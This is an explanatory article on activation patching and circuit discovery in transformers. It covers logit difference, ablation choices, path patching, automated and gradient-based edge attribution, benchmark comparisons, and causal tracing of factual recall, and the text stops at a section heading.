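# Activation patching and circuits in transformers: how the methods work and why their findings depend on the prompts studied

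## The parts of a transformer and what a circuit is

Activation patching is a method for finding out what the parts of a neural network do. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt, replaces an internal component's output with its output on a different prompt, and measures how much the model's answer changes. By running many such experiments, researchers may identify a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components, or of the connections between them, that they think carries out one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Both ideas belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow.

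Nearly all research on activation patching and circuits studies transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models. Much of it uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is still the usual test bed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results on GPT-2 because no other model works with all the earlier circuit-finding methods.

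The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small continues the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Most readers would expect "Mary" next. We can introduce all the parts of the model by following that sentence through it.

### One sentence through the model

The model first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about fifty thousand. Here the comma and each word are separate tokens, fourteen in total. For each token, the model looks up a list of 768 numbers, called its embedding, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position, so the two occurrences of "John" start out slightly different.

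These sums are the starting values of the residual stream. Each of the fourteen positions has its own stream, which is a running total. Every later component reads the total, computes something from it, and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it. Whatever a component adds stays in the total unless a later component cancels it.

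GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and each holds twelve attention heads followed by one MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information from one position to another. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. The head's output at position $i$ is

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ are fixed after training, and they determine what the head copies from a position and in what form it writes the copy. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ determine which positions the head copies from. These weights are positive and sum to one over the current and earlier positions. The head computes them anew for each prompt by matching a "query" vector from position $i$ against a "key" vector from each position $j$. So a head that puts most of its weight on "Mary" at the final "to" can carry that name's identity to the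 position where the model predicts the next word. Some heads in GPT-2 small do roughly this, and others steer those heads' attention away from "John".

Researchers usually label a head by its layer and then its number within that layer, counting both from zero. Head 9.6 is therefore the seventh head in the tenth layer. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, labeled 0.0 to 11.11.

An MLP layer reads the stream after the heads in its own layer have added to it, applies a non-linear function, and adds the result back. It processes each position separately, so at the final "to" it can use information about "Mary" only if a head has already moved that information there.

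After the last layer the model takes the stream at the final position and multiplies it by one more matrix, the unembedding $W_U$. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Because multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum, the scores split up in the same way as the stream does, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, spell out:

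$$\text{logits} = W_U x^{(0)} + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_U\,(\text{head output}) + \sum_{\text{MLP layers}} W_U\,(\text{MLP output}),$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the starting embedding at the final position. Each head and each MLP layer thus makes its own contribution to the score of "Mary". The equation leaves out one complication. Transformers rescale the stream before reading it (layer normalisation), and the scaling factor depends on the whole total, so the split is exact only if one treats that factor as a constant.

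### Logit difference

To say that a component matters for the sentence about Mary and John, one needs a number that goes up when the model does better. The usual choice is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Suppose, with invented figures, that the two scores come about like this:

| Contribution from | to "Mary" | to "John" | to the difference |
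|---|---|---|---|
| a component that favours any first name | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| a component that copies "Mary" | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| a component that lowers the repeated name | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| everything else | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 12 | 3 |

A logit difference of 3 means that the model gives "Mary" about twenty times the probability of "John", since $e^3 \approx 20$, whatever scores the other tokens have. The measure suits this task because it leaves out components like the one in the first row, which helps the model predict that a name comes next but doesn't affect the choice between the two names. On 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56 and ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because much of the rest goes to other tokens that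 could follow "to".

Probabilities do not add up across components. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which could raise its probability from 0.2% to 1.5% or from 50% to 88%, so how important a component looks would depend on the starting probability. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) regard the logit difference as a more natural unit because the residual stream is a sum, and a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference but not to a probability. They also point out that the difference rises when the wrong answer's logit falls, so an experiment that merely damages a model that had favoured "John" can look like an improvement. Checking the two logits separately guards against this mistake.

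### From a sum to a graph

Chen and colleagues derive a graph from the residual stream, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. If a component computes some function of $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of two earlier components, it has an incoming edge from each of them. Every output stays in the running total, so edges can also skip layers. For example, head 9.6 receives the output of head 0.1 both directly and as transformed by the layers in between. The program that runs the model never computes these long-range connections one by one, but they exist because the running total can be separated into its terms.

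In a transformer's graph, each attention head receives an edge from the input embedding and from every component in earlier layers. Each MLP layer receives edges from those and from the heads in its own layer. The output node receives an edge from every other node. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A count by hand gives the same total, with 157 edges into the output node, 1,014 into the twelve MLP layers and 31,320 into the attention heads. The count for the heads includes three edges from each sender to each head, one each for the head's queries, keys and values (the vectors $W_V x_j$ that it copies). Counting those three as one gives 11,611 edges for the whole model.

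The graph therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the model into nodes. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, list this choice as a separate step in the usual workflow, after choosing a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure, and before any patching. Nodes can be as small as single neurons inside the MLP layers. Researchers can also split nodes by position, as Wang and colleagues did, so that the same head at "John" and at the final "to" counts as two nodes.

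A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. Wang and colleagues define it as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Hanna and colleagues are stricter and ask for the smallest subgraph whose behaviour is faithful to that of the whole model on a given task. The test is to run the model with everything outside the subgraph ablated, meaning that the researcher replaces those outputs with values that lack the relevant information, and to see whether the logit difference stays about where it was. (In earlier work on image models the word had another sense. There the nodes were features, meaningful directions in a network's internal space, and not components.)

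A task here is a set of prompt pairs together with a measure. For subject-verb agreement, one pair is "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", and the measure compares the model's preference for "are" with its preference for "is". A circuit is defined for a particular model and set of prompts, so anyone looking for a circuit in GPT-2 small must first specify what the model is supposed to do and on which sentences. Even for a fixed task, there may be more than one circuit. Chen and colleagues found subgraphs that overlap very little but perform the same task equally well, and they advise against speaking of *the* mechanism.

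### Why researchers turned to interventions

One easier way to study a model's parts is to run the model, record what happens inside, and look for patterns that go with the behaviour. Attention weights are the most tempting record to use because they already show which words a head draws on.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether such maps explain predictions. In one example, a network judged a film review to be negative with most of its attention on the word "waste". They constructed a very different set of weights, centred on "was", and the network's output stayed the same. Randomly shuffling the original weights also barely changed the output. Their networks were mostly recurrent, an older design that reads a text word by word, and attention maps did better in the simpler networks they tested, so the result may not hold for transformers. *Attention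 is not not Explanation* (2019) disputed the step from "other weights would give the same answer" to "these weights explain nothing", and proposed a different test of whether attention weights hold useful information. Despite this objection, an attention map alone does not show whether the output depended on the weights in it.

Probes have a similar limitation. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as a verb's tense, from a network's internal numbers. High accuracy shows that the property is present there, but not that the network uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks, every main verb in the training data was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. Probes still identified tense correctly 82.2% of the time in the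 simplest of these networks, compared with 82.4% in the same design trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word embeddings. These networks were not transformers either, but there is reason to expect the same result in transformers, because what one component adds to the residual stream remains in the total. A probe can detect it many layers later even if no later component reads it.

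*Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed the information about one linguistic property at a time from a language model's internal representation, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87.0 points, while removing named entities lowered it by only 10.8. There was no visible relation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing that property hurt the model's predictions. The comparison covered only a handful of properties, too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but it does show that a probe's success at reading a property doesn't reliably indicate how much the model's predictions depend on it.

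*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Questions on the lowest rung are about whether two things are associated, those on the next are about whether changing one changes the other, and those on the highest are about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Probes and attention maps provide evidence for questions on the lowest rung. To say that a head *does* something, a researcher needs evidence from at least the second rung, which means changing the head's output and measuring the effect on the logit difference. Patching makes that change while disturbing little else.

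### One set of prompts and all the others

The main limit of evidence from interventions on circuits is that it depends on the prompts tested. According to Joshi and colleagues, circuit discovery by itself supports only the claim that ablating the circuit's parts changes the model's behaviour on those prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda, who recommend patching, similarly say that its results do not extend to behaviour outside the prompt distributions in the experiment.

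Those distributions tend to be narrow. Wang and colleagues made theirs by filling fifteen templates with random names, places and objects. Conmy and colleagues explained the reasons for working this way in 2023. Researchers had reverse-engineered some very small networks on every input of the kind they were trained for, but nobody could do that for a language model. A sharply defined task at least isolates one algorithm, rather than the mixture of several that a vague task would yield. Wang and colleagues compare these tasks to model organisms, such as the flies and mice that biologists study to learn about other species.

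A circuit found on one task distribution may not explain how the model handles other inputs, so this has to be tested. If the same parts do the same work elsewhere, a head that copies names in the templates also copies names in novels and news reports, and the circuit describes the model's behavior more generally. But the head may do something else on other text, or other parts may take over the copying. In that case, the circuit describes only how the model handles the fifteen templates.

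A circuit could score equally well on the templates by answering with the recipient or by answering with the name that occurs only once. The two rules always agree there because every sentence names the giver twice and the recipient once. They would differ on a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary felt faint, so John gave a drink to", where each name occurs twice, but none of the templates has this form.

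## How patching experiments work and where the choice of prompts enters

A patching experiment compares two prompts, so the researcher must first decide how they will differ. For the sentence about Mary and John, one option is to replace the second "John" with "Mary". The altered sentence reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer is now "John". The original sentence is called the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt. Both have the same number of tokens, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

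The basic experiment takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt. The researcher stores the output of every component at every position and notes the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John".
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt. The researcher notes the same difference, still "Mary" minus "John".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's output with its stored value from the clean run. All later components then work from the altered residual stream.

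Say the logit difference is +3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and +2 in the patched run. The normalised effect is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = 0.75 .$$

Restoring this one component brings back three quarters of the difference between the two prompts. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. The researcher repeats the patched run for each component of interest and averages over many pairs of prompts. One reason to average is that models favour some words regardless of the sentence. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching* (2023), notes that GPT-2 small has a fixed bias of about one logit towards "John" over "Mary", which cancels if each pair also appears with the prompts swapped.

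A patch can inflate this score, as well as the raw logit difference, just by damaging the model. Suppose the difference is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A patch that wipes out the logits of both names gives a difference of 0, which closes half the gap and scores 0.5.

Nanda ran the experiment on GPT-2 small with a pair of this kind, patching the whole residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, patching affected the output only at the repeated name in the second clause. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final position, where the model makes its prediction, and it stayed there. So the information about which name is repeated moves directly from the repeated name to the final position in those layers. The experiment does not show what the model does with that information. Some heads might carry the name itself to the final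 position, or they might carry a signal that the name is a repeat, and the map of effects would look much the same.

### Restoring and breaking

The researcher can also reverse the experiment with the same pair of prompts, by running the clean prompt and inserting one component's corrupted value. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call restoring clean values denoising. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

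Suppose two components, A and B, both feed into the model's answer. In one version of the model the answer requires both, and in another either one is enough.

| | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The answer requires A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The answer fails |
| The answer requires A or B | The answer recovers | No effect, because B is still clean |

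Restoration tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and corruption tests whether it is necessary to keep it. A researcher who only corrupts one component at a time will miss both members of a redundant pair. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup heads that take over when another head fails. Corrupting both components together would reveal the pair, but there are many possible pairs to test.

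Restoration can also miss most of a chain. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the answer, which reveals every part of the circuit. Restoring them one at a time reveals only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects the clean values of everything before it, whereas restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" corrupted.

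### What to put in a component's place

To remove a component's information, the researcher has to choose a replacement for its output. Zero ablation uses zeros. This requires no second prompt, but a head's output may never be close to zero on real text, and later components may depend on its usual level. Hanna and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that zero ablation can break a model even when the component has nothing to do with the task.

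Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, the reference distribution. This keeps the usual level, although the average of many different vectors may not resemble any of them. Resample ablation uses the component's output on one other prompt, so the replacement is always a value that the model really produces. Inserting a corrupted value, as in the table above, is resample ablation with a carefully matched prompt. (Some early work on factual recall corrupted its prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings.)

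Matched prompts also help narrow down why a component matters. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in". Zeroing a component on this prompt could hurt the answer because the component handles English, landmarks, or statements about places. Replacing its value with the one from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of statement the same. The experiment therefore cannot find the components that handle English.

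### Total effects, direct effects and path patching

Patching a component changes the residual stream for all later components, so the measured change in the logit difference is the patched component's total effect, along all routes to the output. Its direct effect is the part that comes from its own contribution to the logits, with every later component held at its original value.

Suppose corrupting head A lowers the logit difference by 2. Head A might add those 2 logits itself, or it might only supply information to head B, which adds them. The total effect is 2 in both cases, but the direct effect is 2 in the first and 0 in the second. Total and direct effects can also differ because of self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of what an ablated component had contributed. At that rate, a head with a direct effect of 1 would have a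 total effect of 0.3.

Path patching isolates the effect one component has through a particular route. To test the direct edge from A to B, the researcher stores A's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, then runs the clean prompt. When the model computes B's input, the researcher subtracts A's clean output and adds its corrupted output, for B only. Components between A and B still read the clean stream, so the change in A's output reaches B only directly. B computes a new output, and the rest of the model runs from there. Using the output node as the receiver instead of B measures A's direct effect on the logits. Patching only the input to B's query tests whether A affects where B attends.

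According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Wang and colleagues used path patching to find their circuit in GPT-2 small, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised it to any number of paths. Path patching can distinguish arrangements that ordinary patching cannot. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example with two components. In one arrangement, the first component affects the output only through the second. In the other, the first affects the output directly, and the second adjusts the strength of the signal.

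### Testing a whole circuit

Once a researcher has a candidate circuit, the test is to ablate everything outside it at once. Let $i_e$ be 1 if edge $e$ is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. Hanna and colleagues run the clean prompt and give each node $v$ the input

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \left[\, i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \,\right],$$

where $z_u$ is what node $u$ outputs during this run and $z'_u$ is what it output on the corrupted prompt. With every edge in the circuit, this is an ordinary clean run. With none, it gives the same result as the corrupted run. Because $z_u$ comes from the current run, errors build up: a node deep in the circuit receives whatever the reduced model has managed to compute so far.

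The usual score for the result is faithfulness,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $G$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, with everything ablated. If the full model scores +3, the empty circuit −1 and the circuit +2, faithfulness is 0.75. The arithmetic is the same as for a single patch because the operation is the same: the researcher starts from the corrupted run and restores some edges.

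Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some heads push against the right answer. A circuit that leaves them out may reach a logit difference of +4, which gives a faithfulness of 1.25. Such a circuit does the task better than the model, so it describes the model less well. A circuit can also score near 1 while missing important components, if the ones that help and the ones that hurt cancel out. Hanna and colleagues therefore treat completeness, meaning that no important component is missing, as a separate requirement, but found no practical way to test it.

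### Automated search

Even GPT-2 small has too many edges to examine by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output node. At each node, it gives the incoming edges their corrupted values one at a time. After each change, it measures how far the reduced model's predictions are from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If removing the edge raises the average divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, the algorithm deletes the edge permanently. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

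On a task in which GPT-2 small completes a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was less reliable on other tasks. Conmy and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the corrupted prompts, and in one case on the order in which the algorithm visited the edges. It also tended to miss heads that work against the right answer. In two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted values but recovered the circuit perfectly when it used zeros, so resample ablation isn't always better.

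ACDC is also slow, because it has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from calculus. If $a$ is a component's output, then for a small change

$$m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}} \;\approx\; (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

The gradient $\partial m/\partial a$, computed in the corrupted run, gives the rate at which the logit difference changes with each number in the component's output. Multiplying each rate by the change in that number between the two runs and adding up the products gives the estimated effect. One backward pass, the procedure also used to compute gradients in training, gives the gradients for all components. Two forward runs and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the effect of every possible patch. For patching each head at each position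 of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times.

The estimate treats the model as linear near the corrupted run. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, it matched real patching well for the outputs of single heads, which are small compared with the residual stream, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. Nanda recommends using it to find candidates to check with real patches.

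Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to edges. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, it multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the measure's gradient with respect to $v$'s input. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) then ranks all edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top $k$. EAP cannot use the KL divergence from the full model as its measure, because before any patch that divergence is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is zero for every edge.

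A flat gradient can make EAP miss an effect with other measures too. Suppose the logit difference rises from 0 to 1 as some activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. The activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so patching in the corrupted value lowers the logit difference from 1 to 0. But the slope at the clean value is zero, so EAP computed there estimates no effect.

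Hanna and colleagues dealt with this in 2024 by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts, a technique known as integrated gradients. In the example, five evenly spaced points would be 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is 1 at two of them and 0 at the other three, so the average slope is 0.4. Multiplied by the change of −2, it gives −0.8, much closer to the true −1. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the two prompts and lets the model compute everything else from the blend:

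$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial m}{\partial(\text{input of } v)}\bigg|_{\,e' + \frac{k}{K}(e-e')} .$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the clean and corrupted embeddings and $K$ is the number of steps, usually five. A slower variant blends the components' outputs instead of the embeddings.

In tests on six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was widest on subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had about 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the essential edge from the input embedding to the first MLP layer too low. EAP-IG was better at ranking the few dozen most important edges, but it did not estimate the effects of real patches more accurately overall. On the Mary-and-John task, circuits from real patching passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from both gradient methods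 levelled off around 0.6 when the methods used the logit difference.

### How the methods compare

A broader comparison came a year later. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested circuit searches on the Mary-and-John task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions. The models ranged from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each method had to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

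$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk .$$

CPR is high when small circuits do the task well, even if they do it better than the full model. CMD is low when circuits behave like the full model, so it rises if they do the task either better or worse.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a small transformer to implement a known circuit. There they could check a ranking of edges against the truth, and they reported the probability that a real circuit edge ranks above one outside the circuit. Some of their results, all for the Mary-and-John task:

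| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen 2.5 (lower is better) | Ranking accuracy, known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended outputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

EAP-IG with blended embeddings did best on average across all tasks and both scores, but several other methods were close behind. The benchmark's tables don't include ACDC, so we can't use them to compare it with the gradient methods.

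The gradient methods are meant to approximate real patching of each edge, yet real patching did badly in two of the three columns. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because it was run on fewer prompts, since it takes so long. They also point out that it tests edges one at a time, while the faithfulness test removes many together. In the case of A or B, neither edge matters alone, so a search that drops every edge with a small effect drops both. But the gradient methods also score edges separately, so this can't be the whole explanation.

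The benchmark's hidden test sentences for the Mary-and-John task use names, objects and templates that do not occur in the public sets, but scores hardly differed between the two. EAP-IG's CMD on GPT-2 small, for example, was 0.03 on both. The new templates still have two names in the first clause and a repeated name in the second, so this shows transfer to new wording but does not test transfer to new kinds of sentence.

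By November 2025, other teams had improved on these scores in a public competition. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that averaging the scores of four methods raised CPR on GPT-2 small to 2.43, compared with just under 1.9 for EAP-IG. Another team noticed that some edges score positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another from the same task. The team dropped these edges and made other changes to how it selected edges, which gave some of the best CMD scores. The same approach did much worse than EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, scoring 0.45 against 0.14 (lower is better). Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method seems to depend on which score is used.

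### Components that do not change between the prompts

All these methods take the prompts as given, and the prompts limit what any of them can find. If a component's output is identical on the clean and corrupted prompts, patching it replaces a vector with the same vector, so the run doesn't change and the effect is exactly zero. The gradient methods also give zero, because they multiply the gradient by the change in the component's output. This is true no matter how heavily the model depends on the component.

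The clean and corrupted versions of the sentence about Mary and John first differ at the tenth token. Attention heads use information only from the current and earlier positions, so the model's computations at the first nine positions are the same in both runs, and every component there scores zero. This includes the components at the second position, which holds the only "Mary" in the clean sentence, even though nothing in the prompt would lead the model to answer "Mary" without that token.

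The same applies to parts that do more general work. Nanda points out that we can't learn from this pair how the model recognises that a name should come next, or that the sentence calls for the recipient. The model has to recognise both things in either prompt. The prompts are deliberately matched this way to isolate the choice between the names from everything else the model does. But a component absent from the results may be unimportant, or it may have done the same essential work in both runs, and we can't tell which from a patching score.

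A faithfulness test on the same prompts also misses a necessary component if its output is the same on every prompt. The test ablates the component by replacing its output with a value taken from those prompts, which leaves the output unchanged. The circuit can therefore omit the component and still score 1, even though it could not do the task if that output were actually removed.

Changing the corrupted prompt changes which components the experiment detects. For "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest an Italian version of the sentence to find the components that track language, and "The Louvre is in" to find those that track the landmark. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" would find the components that select which fact to recall. They advise narrow changes for exploring a model and a wide range of changes for confirming a circuit. Mueller and colleagues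 say that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, the circuit is for choosing the right name over a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

### What an average leaves in place

Mean ablation has a similar limit, which depends on the reference distribution. Write a head's output on prompt $x$ as

$$z(x) = \bar z + d(x),$$

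where $\bar z$ is the head's average over the reference prompts and $d(x)$ is how far this prompt departs from it. Mean ablation replaces $z(x)$ with $\bar z$. It removes $d(x)$ and leaves $\bar z$ where it was, so anything the head writes on every reference prompt survives the ablation.

The prompts used to compute a head's average output can change how important the head looks when that average replaces its output. Suppose a head raises the logits of first names by 4, 5 and 6 on three template sentences, for an average of 5. Replacing its output with that average changes the three contributions by +1, 0 and −1, so the head looks almost unimportant. Now suppose its average over ordinary web text, where the next word is seldom a name, is 0.5. Replacing its output with this average lowers the contributions by 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, so the head looks like one of the most important in the model.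 Using an average over templates, as Wang and colleagues did, can show what the head contributes to choosing among names, while using an average over web text also includes what it contributes to predicting a name at all.

Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with both kinds of replacement value, keeping the model and the task the same. On GPT-2 small, its CMD on the Mary-and-John task was 0.03 with values from the corrupted prompts and 0.29 with mean values. Part of that gap arose because the test also used corrupted prompts, which favoured circuits found with them. On the small transformer with a known circuit, where no such advantage exists, mean values did slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.73. So a circuit can look much worse simply because the search and the test used different replacement values.

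### Roles that an average over prompts hides

Even with suitable replacement values, a search usually reduces each component to one number, its average effect over the task distribution. Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit difference on 5 prompts out of 100 and nothing on the other 95, so its average effect is 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.5, the search drops this head but keeps one that adds 0.6 on every prompt. If the prompt mix were changed so that the first head added 4 on 50 of the 100 prompts, its average effect would be 2 and the search would include it in the circuit, even though the model is the same.

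Leaving this head out of the circuit would barely lower an average faithfulness score. Suppose that on each of 100 prompts the full model has a logit difference of +3 and the empty circuit has −1. A circuit that lacks only this head scores +3 on 95 of the prompts and −1 on the other 5, where it gives the wrong answer. Its average logit difference is 2.8, so its faithfulness is (2.8 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.95 across all the prompts, but 0 on those 5.

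Effects with opposite signs can cancel out when averaged. An edge that adds 2 on half of the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero. Some of the unstable edges that Arad and colleagues describe may be of this kind. Dropping them can make a circuit more faithful on average, and is right where the changes of sign are only noise. But an edge may also change sign because the model uses it differently on two kinds of sentence, and then dropping it removes evidence that the task involves two mechanisms. A researcher can check by plotting the effect for each prompt and looking at what the prompts with the same sign have in common.

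## Factual recall: tracing facts to MLP layers

Activation patching comes partly from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a treatment affects an outcome. Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. The drug then has a direct effect on recovery and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues first applied the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). There, the treatment is a change to the prompt, and the mediator is a neuron or attention head.

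Vig and colleagues studied gender bias, mainly in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure the indirect effect through one component, they used an ordinary patch, keeping "nurse" in the prompt but giving the component its value from the "man" prompt.

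They ran the neuron experiments on 2,873 prompts, made from 17 templates and 169 professions, and found the largest effects in the embeddings and the first layer. For attention heads they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". In GPT-2 small, patching the attention weights of ten heads had as much effect as patching all 144, and the first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5. Gender bias therefore appeared at different depths in the two experiments, but they used different prompts and patched different kinds of component, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

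### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the same approach to look for where a model stores facts. They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the subject is the Space Needle and the object is Seattle. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters.

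Their method, causal tracing, corrupts the prompt with noise instead of a second subject. The text stays the same, but the researcher adds random numbers to the embedding of each of the subject's tokens. The numbers come from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is three times that of the embeddings. The model then usually fails to recall the fact. In the third run, the researcher adds the same noise but restores one state, the whole residual stream at one token position after one layer, to its clean value. The indirect effect of the state is

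$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{noised, state restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noised}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state recovered up to 8.7 of those points, with the peak at layer 15 on the last token of the subject. States in the last layers at the final position also had large effects, as expected. When Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs, they recovered up to 6.6 points at the last subject token, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

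Meng and colleagues also tested whether the effect of restoring a state depends on the MLP layers. Restoring an early state changes the output of every later MLP layer at that position, so they restored the state but held those outputs at their noised values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead produced no such pattern. They concluded that middle MLP layers take in the subject's name and add facts about the subject to the residual stream, and that attention heads in higher layers copy those facts to the final position. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact.

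The average pattern has since appeared in other models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the traces on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and selects layers 3 to 10 because the gap between severing MLP layers and severing attention is widest there. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right. It also locates the effect in early to middle layers at the last subject token, with supporting results from a gradient method and from knocking out MLP layers.

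### Noise or another subject

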